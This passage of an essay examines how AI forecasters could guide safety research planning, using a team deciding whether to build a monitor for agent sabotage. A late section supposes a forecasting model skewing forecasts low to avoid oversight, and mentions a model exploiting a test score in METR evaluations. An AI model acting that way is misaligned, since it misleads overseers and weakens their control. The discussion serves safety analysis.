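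Qwen's advantage may be partly due to its ideas being vaguer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each idea in a sample for generality, from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers. GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen's 6.5. The most specific ideas matched a later paper about 21% of the time, and the most general ones about 41%. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's advantage came from vagueness.

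It is also unclear whether people would agree with the judge. In a study of the earlier version, eight people decided whether ideas and papers matched, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the later papers may also have been in the models' training data.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would mostly help the monitoring team avoid duplicating work, since another monitor adds little if several groups are about to publish similar ones. But a forecast that "researchers will improve the monitoring of AI agents" would match many papers without indicating whether any of the monitors would work on the team's own projects.

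The team also needs to know whether the monitor will arrive in time, and models seem especially weak at predicting timing. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, GPT-5.4 did well on multiple-choice questions about how an advance would happen. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When asked for a date, it gave one that was an average of 9.5 months too late. A model might therefore correctly predict how other groups will build their monitors but be wrong about whether the team can wait for them.

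### How much a finding will matter

Each of the usual proxies for research impact omits part of what makes safety research valuable. For example, a monitor can score higher than other monitors on a test without preventing any harm.

| Proxy | What it shows | What it leaves out for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Another group gets the same result | Whether the result matters, or holds for future models |
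| Adoption | Developers use the method | Secret use, and whether the method reduces risk |
| Citations | Other researchers refer to the work | Unpublished work, and the reasons for the attention |
| Later expert ratings | Informed people think the work helped | Any reliable knowledge of what would have happened without it |

Replication is probably the easiest outcome to forecast. In machine learning, another group can often repeat an experiment within weeks, so forecasters get feedback quickly. Researchers in psychology and economics have already run prediction markets on whether published findings will replicate, and the traders have done better than chance.

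Bansal and colleagues note that language models overestimated the size of effects when forecasting the results of social science experiments. In their own tests, all five models underestimated large effects. A correction learned in one field could therefore make forecasts worse in another.

A monitor may catch 90% of sabotage by today's agents every time someone repeats the test and still miss most sabotage by next year's agents. A failed replication can also be valuable for safety if it stops companies from relying on a defence that doesn't work.

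Adoption is a closer measure of what the team wants than citations are, since a monitor that nobody uses can't prevent anything. However, companies may adopt a method because it makes their products more useful, and they may not disclose the security measures that matter most. Citations are easier to count, but papers on crowded topics tend to get more of them, and a monitor that a company builds for itself and never describes in public will get none.

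Experts can consider all of this, including harm that never happened, but their judgments may not be reliable. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. These experts were predicting results. People looking back several years later would know much more, but they would also know which methods had become popular, and might confuse those with the ones that had helped.

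The hardest problem is that successful safety research may leave no visible trace. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of serious sabotage each year without a monitor and a 2% chance with one. The chance of ten years without an incident is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, without the monitor and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, with it. If an observer initially gives the monitor a 50% chance of working this well and a 50% chance of doing nothing, ten quiet years should raise the first probability only to

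0.82 / (0.82 + 0.66) = 55%

Fifty similar companies would provide better evidence, with about 20 incidents expected over the decade without the monitor and 10 with it. But a planner would have to wait ten years for that evidence, and half of the companies might have to go without the monitor for comparison.

The team could get a faster answer by hiding sabotaged runs among its agents' real work and counting how many the monitor finds. This experiment would address part of the impact question, and machine forecasters are better at predicting experimental results than impact. The team still wouldn't know how often agents will attempt sabotage, or whether real attempts will resemble the planted ones.

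Another option is to split impact into the chance that a method works, the chance that developers adopt it if it works, and the harm it would then prevent. Suppose monitor A has a 60% chance of working and a 50% chance of adoption if it works, and would then prevent a loss of 10 engineer-years. Its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 engineer-years. Monitor B has a 30% chance of working and an 80% chance of adoption if it works, and would then prevent a loss of 20 engineer-years, so its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 engineer-years.

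Machine forecasters could estimate the first two numbers for each monitor, and the team could eventually check those estimates. But B's benefit is higher only because of the harm it would prevent, and no forecaster has a record of estimating that harm. If the figure for harm were 10 for both monitors, B's benefit would fall to 2.4 and the team would choose A.

Earlier proposals have the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested predicting the influence of philosophy papers, but influence reflects attention more than value. Sempere's questions about research agendas need someone to judge the outcomes later. A safety team could start collecting its own evidence by recording forecasts for a few dozen new projects and asking outside experts to rate the projects two or three years later. A backtest on famous older papers would be much less informative because the model's training data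 would already contain information about their impact.

### What happens to unusual ideas

If safety teams use these forecasts to decide what to fund, they may underfund unusual ideas, because a forecaster learns from past work and an unusual idea has few close precedents. Wen and colleagues saw one version of this problem when they gave GPT-4.1 only the abstracts of related papers, which made it favour older ideas. Giving it summaries of the whole papers instead reduced the bias.

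A team can also undervalue unusual ideas if it asks only which idea is most likely to work. Suppose an ordinary idea has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 1, and an unusual one has a 10% chance of producing a benefit of 10. The team would pick the ordinary idea, although the unusual one has the higher expected benefit, 1.0 compared with 0.6.

Asking about expected benefit does not fully solve the problem. If the forecaster gives the unusual idea a 5% chance instead of 10%, its expected benefit falls to 0.5 and the ordinary idea ranks higher. A team would need roughly 200 settled forecasts to tell whether events given a 5% chance actually happen 10% of the time, and few safety teams will ever have that many for unusual projects.

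These mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the team never tries the ideas that the forecaster ranks low, it won't discover that some of them were good, and its records will contain only the kinds of idea the forecaster ranks high. Foster and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in the experiments they used to develop their forecaster. The agent that produced those experiments had put more effort into solutions with good early scores, which gave those solutions more chances to do well later.

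A common reply is that a team can use forecasts to set priorities without rejecting any ideas, by starting with the highest-ranked ones and keeping the rest for later. This also gives researchers less reason to tailor proposals to the forecaster. Wang and colleagues' longer test worked this way. In each of eight rounds, 16 new ideas arrived and the forecaster picked three to run, while the others stayed available. The forecaster also learned from each round's results, so an idea it first ranked low could move up.

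But by the end of that test, 128 ideas had arrived and the forecaster had picked only 24. Nobody had formally rejected the other 104, which were still on the list, but when ideas arrive faster than a team can test them, giving an idea low priority has much the same effect as rejecting it.

The team can better protect unusual ideas by setting aside some of its time for them. For example, it could choose four of every five projects by forecast and draw the fifth at random from the low-ranked ideas. The random projects would show whether the forecaster is rejecting good ideas, though a team that completes five projects a year would get only one of these results each year. Short pilot experiments would provide evidence sooner. If the team could test each of its eight monitor ideas in two days, it could test them all in 16 days and would not have to reject any based only on a written description.

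## Giving forecasters a reason to be calibrated

The researchers behind the monitoring team's eight ideas know them best, but each researcher has a reason to exaggerate. Someone who calls an idea almost certain to work may get to build it, and people may have forgotten the claim by the time the results arrive. Funders have a similar reason to oversell the projects they support, and AI companies can attract investors and staff by predicting rapid progress. Vague claims are even safer for the people who make them, because nobody can show that they were wrong.

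Scoring forecasts could change these incentives by making errors visible. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift et al., 2017) makes this argument about intelligence analysts. Verbal estimates such as "likely" make it hard to hold analysts accountable, because it is unclear what would count as a good forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute applies the same principle to AI experts in LEAP, its monthly panel. When it introduced the panel, it compared the experts' forecasts with statements by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term. A month earlier, Elon Musk had given a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Only Musk gave a number, and neither man specified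 how to judge whether his forecast had come true. The quotations don't show that either man exaggerated for gain, since both may have believed what they said.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that scoring rules designed to get honest answers from human experts could also be the training objective for an *oracle AI*, a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own.

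### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the probability that he or she states. The forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and a penalty of p² with probability 1 − q, so

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out gives q − 2pq + p², which is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Stating a different number doesn't change q(1 − q), which depends only on what the forecaster believes. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster should state exactly what he or she believes. The table shows the scores for someone who believes 70%.

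| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

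An honest forecaster can still be badly calibrated. If events of some kind happen a fraction r of the time, a forecaster who gives each of them probability p will have an average squared error of (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Someone who sincerely says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time therefore scores 0.04 worse per question, on average, than a calibrated forecaster, and the mistake will show up in a long record of scores.

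A short record may not reward the better-calibrated forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% has a 70% chance of outscoring one who says 70%. Over 20 independent questions like this, the overconfident forecaster comes out ahead 11% of the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to reliably separate skill from luck.

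### The same rule as a training signal

A language model doesn't need to want a good score for the rule to work. During training, software calculates how the score would change if the model's probability were slightly higher, then adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score. For one question with outcome o, the Brier score changes at a rate of

2(p − o)

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of ten similar events, and seven of them happen. The rate at which the squared error changes as the probability rises is 2(0.9 − 1) = −0.2 for each of the seven and 2(0.9 − 0) = 1.8 for each of the other three. The average is (7 × −0.2 + 3 × 1.8) / 10 = 0.4. Since this is positive, raising the probability would make the score worse, so training lowers it. At 70%, the average is zero and the adjustments cancel out.

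Language models already learn to predict text with a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the usual training objective is equivalent to the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Lightning Rod's small trained model suggests that training with a proper scoring rule works for forecasting too, although the model's good Brier score measures overall accuracy, and calibration is only part of that.

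### Whether scoring improves people's forecasts

In the clearest test, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. It told one randomly chosen group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. A control group could win the same prizes by random draw.

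The typical person in the scored group was about a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate than the typical person in the control group, and spent about 41 minutes on the survey compared with 37. So the chance of a prize for accuracy seems to improve forecasts at least a little.

However, the experiment doesn't show that scoring improves calibration. The main measure used only each person's central estimate. A second measure also used the upper and lower estimates, but it added up their squared distances from the outcome, so people could do well by giving nearly the same number for every estimate, even if they were very uncertain.

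Moore and colleagues measured calibration in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. Over three years, 2,860 people made almost half a million forecasts on 344 questions about world events. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and by one point among people who were trained and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year.

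The forecasters Moore and colleagues studied were much better calibrated than the political experts in an earlier long-term survey, who were persistently overconfident. Those experts had no reward for accuracy and no prompt, clear feedback. But they also lacked training in probability, and Moore and colleagues did not compare scored forecasters with unscored ones, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scoring.

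Explaining the payoffs in detail can make people less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a red urn had been chosen instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. Their probability of winning $8 was one minus the Brier score. If the chance of red was 80%, a student who reported 80% would win 84% of the time, and one who reported 70% would win 83%.

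In one experiment, students could see the honest answer on the screen, and the instructions said that honesty gave them the best chance of winning. Yet when they also saw the exact payoffs, they often moved their answers towards 50%. An earlier version of the study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports that error rates were above 40% and only 15% of students consistently told the truth. Students who didn't see the payoffs made fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but many answers were still wrong. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms the bias.

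A forecaster who believes 15% but reports 25% could lead the monitoring team to build a monitor it doesn't need. The team should probably tell its forecasters that honesty earns the best expected score and show them their past results, but leave out the payoff table. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying, so their result is a reason to explain the rewards differently rather than drop them.

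### Prizes for first place

A forecasting contest with one prize undermines the Brier score's incentive to be honest, because forecasters care about beating each other rather than about the score itself. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the one who says 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

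Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict college basketball results. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The simplest fix is to pay each forecaster according to their own score. Organisers often prefer a single large prize because it attracts attention and is easier to pay. In that case, they can choose the winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can always give forecasters a strict incentive to report honestly.

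With two forecasters, for example, the organiser could give each a 50% chance of the prize, plus half the amount by which that person's Brier score beats the other's. The woman who believes 80% would then have a 50.5% chance of winning if she said 80% and a 49.4% chance if she said 95%. Honesty again gives her the better chance, but the winner is chosen almost at random.

One method is to run a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But this method guarantees honesty only if news about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, and on AI questions it often does. Developers competing for places on a bot leaderboard have a similar reason to make extreme forecasts, though a long series of varied questions makes doing so less attractive.

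### Choosing questions and gaming impact

A forecaster can also improve an average Brier score by answering only easy questions. A calibrated person who answers only when 95% sure will average 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while one who answers questions when 60% sure will average 0.24. Comparing forecasters on the same questions mostly solves this. Metaculus's peer scores make this comparison, but forecasters can still choose questions where they expect to know more than the others.

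The monitoring team should assign its questions instead of asking for volunteers, who may skip the hardest ones, because those may be the questions that most affect its plans. This is easy with machine forecasters, which can answer every question for little money. The team should also record all the forecasts before any outcome is known. Otherwise a developer could run ten versions of a forecaster and publish only the results of the most accurate one.

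Scores for research impact have a further weakness, because the forecaster may be able to change the result. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that two AI companies will report using her monitoring method. Her Brier score will be 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't, so she now has a reason to persuade two friends at AI companies to try it once and mention it in a report. For a forecast p, the difference between the two scores is

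p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

If the researcher forecasts 50%, her score doesn't depend on the outcome. The more confident her forecast is, the more she gains from making it come true. If funding also depends on the impact score, she has a much stronger reason to manipulate it.

The team can ask outsiders to make the forecast, keep it private until the question is settled, and have people who don't know the forecast judge the outcome. It can also require a result that is hard to fake, such as a company running the monitor for six months. These precautions are there because researchers have an incentive to game the score, though how often they would do so probably depends on how much money is involved.

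### When the answer comes too late

The team's question about research impact will not resolve until the end of 2029, and a researcher who expects to change jobs before then may not care about the score. Some questions will never resolve, such as how much sabotage would have happened without a monitor.

*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. The closer the prediction, the larger the reward. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same, because the best guess at that group's median is then the forecaster's own best guess at the truth.

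The method would also reward a group that agreed without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero, or all could do a quick search and say 100 million, or all could build careful models and say 500 million. Their answers match in each case, so nobody gains by changing an answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always works carefully, the others can match that person only by working carefully too.

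In the experiment with 1,284 people, a third group competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. On central estimates, this group was about as accurate as the group scored with the Brier rule, and both did better than the control group. When the other estimates were included, the Brier group did slightly better. This is encouraging, but the questions resolved within a month, and nobody can check the method this way on questions that resolve in 20 years or never.

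Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions without answers. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. If asked an ordinary conditional question, forecasters might have predicted more deaths with a mask rule even if they thought masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues therefore told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. The monitoring team could similarly ask two panels how much damage to expect over the next year if it installed the monitor tomorrow, and how much if it didn't.

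A forecaster who thinks the other panel is biased has a reason to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are usually well calibrated, so forecasters shouldn't expect the panel to be biased. That reply is weaker for AI, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Someone who believed an event had a 25% chance but expected the panel to say 10% would have earned more by saying 10%.

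Private information creates a similar problem. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. But if the fact is an unreleased model's test result, outsiders have almost no chance of finding it, and an AI company employee on the panel would do best to ignore it.

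Forecasters may also coordinate secretly, which Karger and colleagues would limit by keeping team membership anonymous. Machines can agree without coordinating, because two copies of one model tend to give the same answer whether or not it is right. A team that uses reciprocal scoring for machines should therefore compare forecasts from systems built on different models, or compare the machines' forecasts with people's.

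*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this kind of scoring for work on catastrophic risks, including judgments of how much different measures would reduce them. The monitoring team would then have a numerical estimate of the harm its monitor would prevent. That estimate would reflect informed opinion, though, and the scores would not show if the whole field were wrong about what works.

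### How LEAP misreported a question

LEAP used a similar approach to make a broad question about AI progress scorable. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

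The two can be quite different, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if not, 20%. The average expected share is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

LEAP scores the question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%, even though they believe 23%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

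Some participants probably answered the simpler question about their own beliefs, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The meaning of the 23% is therefore unclear. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

It also defended asking about the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. The institute added that the error had no large effect on its main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. He proposes asking for the expert's own probability first, then asking separately what the panel will choose. The monitoring team could do the same, using the first answer for its decision and the second for scoring.

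### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules makes this assumption. But a well-known forecast that AI will soon master a benchmark might lead companies to assign more people to it, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling. A forecast of disaster might lead to precautions that prevent the disaster, which would make the forecast self-defeating. Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes *performative*.

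Suppose that after a forecaster publishes a probability p for a benchmark result, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p

With a forecast of 0%, the actual chance would be 36%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast attracts enough effort to add 4 points to that chance. The only accurate forecast is 60%, since 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a *fixed point*. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

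The forecaster can do better by exaggerating. A forecast of 80% raises the actual chance to 68%, and the expected score is 0.68 × 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.232. The forecast is now 12 points too high, but the expected score still improves because the event has become more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases, and that under fairly general assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. With the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the error is at most the strength of the influence (0.4 here) times the distance between the forecast and 50%. For yes-or-no questions, one can design a rule that keeps the error as small as one likes, but accuracy would affect the score enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

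There can also be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate once people have reacted to them. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a system that optimized only its score would have no reason to prefer the forecast that probably leaves the bank safe to the one that probably leads to its collapse.

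The monitoring team could face a question with no accurate forecast. Suppose its reviewers have a 30% chance of being overwhelmed without a monitor and a 5% chance with one, and the team builds the monitor whenever the forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then leads the team to build the monitor, which lowers the actual chance to 5%, while any other forecast leaves it at 30%.

Asking for two conditional forecasts avoids the contradiction, because 30% without a monitor and 5% with one are both correct whatever the team does. But only one condition will occur, and the forecaster can influence which. Suppose the chance without a monitor is really 15%. If the forecaster reports 15%, the team doesn't build the monitor, and the expected Brier score is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. If the forecaster says 25% instead, the team builds the monitor, so the false 25% is never tested. Only the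 accurate 5% forecast is scored, with a better (lower) expected score of about 0.05.

Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal to fix this by sometimes making the decision at random. If the team occasionally skipped the monitor regardless of the forecast, and gave those cases enough extra weight in the scoring, the false 25% would lower the forecaster's score on average. A team might accept this for small decisions, but it would be hard to justify leaving a dangerous system unmonitored just to score a forecaster.

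A more practical fix is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. In the benchmark example, suppose a system first forecasts 30%. The actual chance becomes 48%, so its developer retrains it to forecast 48%. With further retraining, the chance becomes 55%, then 58%, and the forecasts approach 60%, which is accurate. Each round of training treats the last outcomes as given and rewards the system only for matching them. Prediction markets with many small traders also end up close to a fixed point, because no trader can move the forecast much.

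*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a different class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation in a model that also allows for audits. Another option is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. All of this work is theory or simulation. It shows how an incentive could distort forecasts, but the size of the distortion depends on how strongly AI companies respond to published forecasts.

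### When the forecaster has a stake

The monitoring team might ask a language model whether the next version of the team's agents will overwhelm its reviewers. If the same company developed the model and the agents, a low forecast would make the company's agents look cheaper to use. The forecasting model might also be the one the monitor would watch. If training had given it a preference for less oversight, it could give a low forecast for that reason.

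A proper scoring rule offers little protection. Suppose the system's best estimate is 30%, but it outputs just under 20% so that the team doesn't build the monitor. Its expected Brier score worsens by only about (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01. Under the earlier assumptions, the team can expect to lose 3 engineer-years instead of 2. Any benefit to the system or its developer worth more than 0.01 on the scoring scale would outweigh the scoring penalty.

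The team would also struggle to detect the bias from outcomes. It takes roughly 110 independent questions to distinguish events that happen 30% of the time from events that happen 20% of the time. A good general record wouldn't rule out bias, because a system with a stake could give honest forecasts about elections and hurricanes and misleading ones only about AI oversight.

None of this is evidence that a model has ever skewed a forecast to protect itself or its developer. But models sometimes look for unintended ways to raise a score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A forecasting agent that can edit web pages or send messages might similarly bring about the event it predicted, if that is easier than predicting accurately. The team can prevent much of this by giving the forecaster read-only access to information.

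The team can look for bias directly by asking the same question several times with only the developers' names swapped. If the forecast falls whenever the agent belongs to the model's own developer, the team has a reason for suspicion after a few dozen runs, without waiting for outcomes. This won't work if the model can recognise its developer's products from their description, so the team should also compare forecasts from several companies' models, without telling any of them that the threshold is 20%. Agreement between them is only partly reassuring, since every AI company might benefit from a forecast that its customers need less oversight.

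## Whether safety researchers should spend effort on this

A safety team can use existing machine forecasters or spend some of its own time building better ones. Asking an existing system about the monitor takes perhaps a day of writing rules and a few dollars of computing. Building a better system could take two engineers six months, as long as building the monitor itself.

### The case for using forecasts and the case for improving them

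The monitoring team has to act on some probability, even if nobody writes it down. In the earlier example, a calibrated forecaster that outputs 60% or 10% saves a little under four months of one engineer's time on one decision. If only one question in twenty led to a saving of that size, the average saving would still be about four working days per question, in return for one day of work. This assumes that the forecaster is calibrated on questions about AI, which nobody has yet shown.

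A project to improve forecasters should be judged by what it adds to the existing ones. Suppose a better system outputs 80% a third of the time and 5% otherwise, which still averages 30%. On the monitor decision, it would save six months of an engineer's time instead of 3.6, or 2.4 months more. If the project took one engineer-year, it would take five decisions of this size to recover that time. One team might need several years to face that many, but ten teams sharing the system could face them in a few months. The case for building a better forecaster for planning therefore depends on other teams using it.

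Forecasting systems may also be worth building for reasons other than planning. Safety researchers want AI systems to give honest, calibrated answers to questions that people can't answer themselves. This is hard to test with open problems in philosophy, because people may be unable to tell whether a new answer is right. Zou and colleagues point out that forecasting questions are hard at first but become easy to grade later. Researchers could use them to study whether a model's stated confidence deserves trust before relying on it for questions whose answers will never be known.

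### Whether better forecasters speed up AI itself

Work on forecasting might make AI systems more capable in general. The Autocast paper discusses this in an X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika on how a piece of AI research affects existential risks such as human extinction. Zou and colleagues ticked the box for work that helps research towards general goals such as prediction, planning, doing research and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems).

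They called the relationship between forecasting and general capabilities unclear, but gave two reasons to hope that forecasting could be improved without advancing general capabilities. Among people at the extremes of IQ, IQ hardly predicts forecasting skill, so forecasting may be a specific ability. Researchers could also build better systems around existing models without improving the models. But if the work proved hard to do without advancing general capabilities, they wrote, "we would suggest that safety researchers stop working on this problem". In his post on open problems, Hendrycks similarly wanted to discourage forecasting work that fed into general capabilities, including reasoning and research.

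A critic on an online forum found the Autocast sheet unconvincing and expected researchers to exploit such questionnaires. ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks but was speaking for himself, replied that without the sheet the researchers would still tell funders that the paper helped safety, and critics would have nothing specific to argue against. He added that the critic hadn't explained what was unconvincing. ThomasW seems right that a written claim is valuable. The sheet's weakness is that it doesn't specify how large an externality would be too large, or who should decide.

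Later evidence makes the argument about IQ look weak. Metaculus found that the underlying model made the biggest difference to a bot's score, so in machines, forecasting skill does seem to come largely from general ability. But it doesn't follow that work on forecasting improves general ability. The leading event forecasters mostly search the news and combine the outputs of models that other companies trained, and a better way to search for election news probably does little to improve the next model.

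Predictors of experimental results, by contrast, have made AI research more efficient. Foster and colleagues used one to speed up an AI research agent, and Wang and colleagues used another to predict which changes would improve the pre-training of language models. Efficiency was the main result in both cases, so "externality" is almost the wrong word for it. Zou and colleagues wrote their stopping condition with near-term political events in mind, but if it is applied to experiment predictors, it has been met.

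A predictor that speeds up capabilities research can speed up safety research too, but safety may still lose ground. Suppose a defence needs 30 months of work and the capability it guards against is 24 months away, so the defence arrives six months late. If a predictor makes all research 20% faster, the times become 25 and 20 months, and the defence is still five months late. If it speeds up only half of the safety work, because the rest isn't experiments, the defence takes 27.5 months and arrives 7.5 months late, which is later than without the predictor. If only the safety team had the predictor, and it still sped up only half of their work, the defence would be 3.5 months late.

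Another reply is that AI companies want these predictors anyway, so a safety team would add little. This is probably true of a general-purpose predictor, but it also weakens the case for a safety team to build one.

The objection is therefore well supported against publishing better predictors of capability experiments, but weak against asking an existing system whether a monitor will be needed. Work on calibration falls in between. Hendrycks notes that many calibration methods leave a model's accuracy unchanged, and he advises against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration because it also tracks general ability. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful to the team, so the work least likely to speed up AI can improve a plan only to a limited extent.

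### False security about rare disasters

Nassim Taleb argues in *Antifragile* that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and makes them more vulnerable to rare events with extreme consequences. Hendrycks lists this among the criticisms of forecasting work, and Zou and colleagues accept much of his argument. They think forecasts are most useful for events with a chance of between about 5% and 95%. They also quote Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, who wrote that nobody knows how to design a tournament for testing probabilities below 1%.

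In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

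Those numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If they answered the same independent questions, their scores would differ only on events with less than a 1% chance. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under the Brier score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned such an event. A group of AI companies could perhaps collect 1,000 questions about small security incidents, but nobody can collect 1,000 comparable questions about AI catastrophes. And if the true chance of each catastrophe were one in a million, all 1,000 questions would almost certainly resolve no.

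Even an accurate forecast can mislead people about a rare event. Zou and colleagues warn that a decision-maker may hear "3%" and assume the event won't happen. An independent 3% risk each year adds up to about 26% over ten years. If the possible loss is large enough, even a 3% risk in a single year is a reason to build the monitor.

People may also respond to a low forecast by taking more risks. Suppose the team gets a forecast of 10%, decides not to build the monitor, and then cuts human reviews because the danger seems low. The forecast was based on the old level of review, so it no longer applies. A forecast can also become an excuse for delay. Zou and colleagues describe leaders who wait for a reliable number before acting, although preventing a risk is often easiest early on.

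A forecasting model also answers only the questions it is given, so it can miss dangers that nobody asks about. Some people may implicitly treat a danger as a one-in-ten-million possibility while others think it has a one-in-ten chance. Zou and colleagues argue that adding such a neglected danger to the list of those being considered is far more useful than refining a familiar probability by a few percentage points. An automated question writer might suggest some neglected dangers, but those used so far start from existing documents, which may omit the same dangers.

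The best reply is that forecasting disasters and preparing for them are separate jobs, and a team can do both. Going without a forecast also doesn't make people cautious, since they may treat an unmeasured risk as zero. This is a fair defence of forecasts about benchmarks and review backlogs, where the probabilities are mostly in a range that people can test. For catastrophes, Taleb's objection is better supported. A team should choose protections against catastrophes by comparing their cost with the possible loss, and it shouldn't cancel one because of a very low probability in a machine-generated forecast.

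### Whether the time would be better spent solving problems

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that doubted whether timelines affect the choice of alignment strategy also made a broader case against forecasting, on the grounds that a researcher could predict everything about advanced AI correctly and do nothing to make it safer. Its author was responding to a prize of up to $1.5 million for work that changed a funder's estimates about AI, and feared that the money would draw people away from finding solutions.

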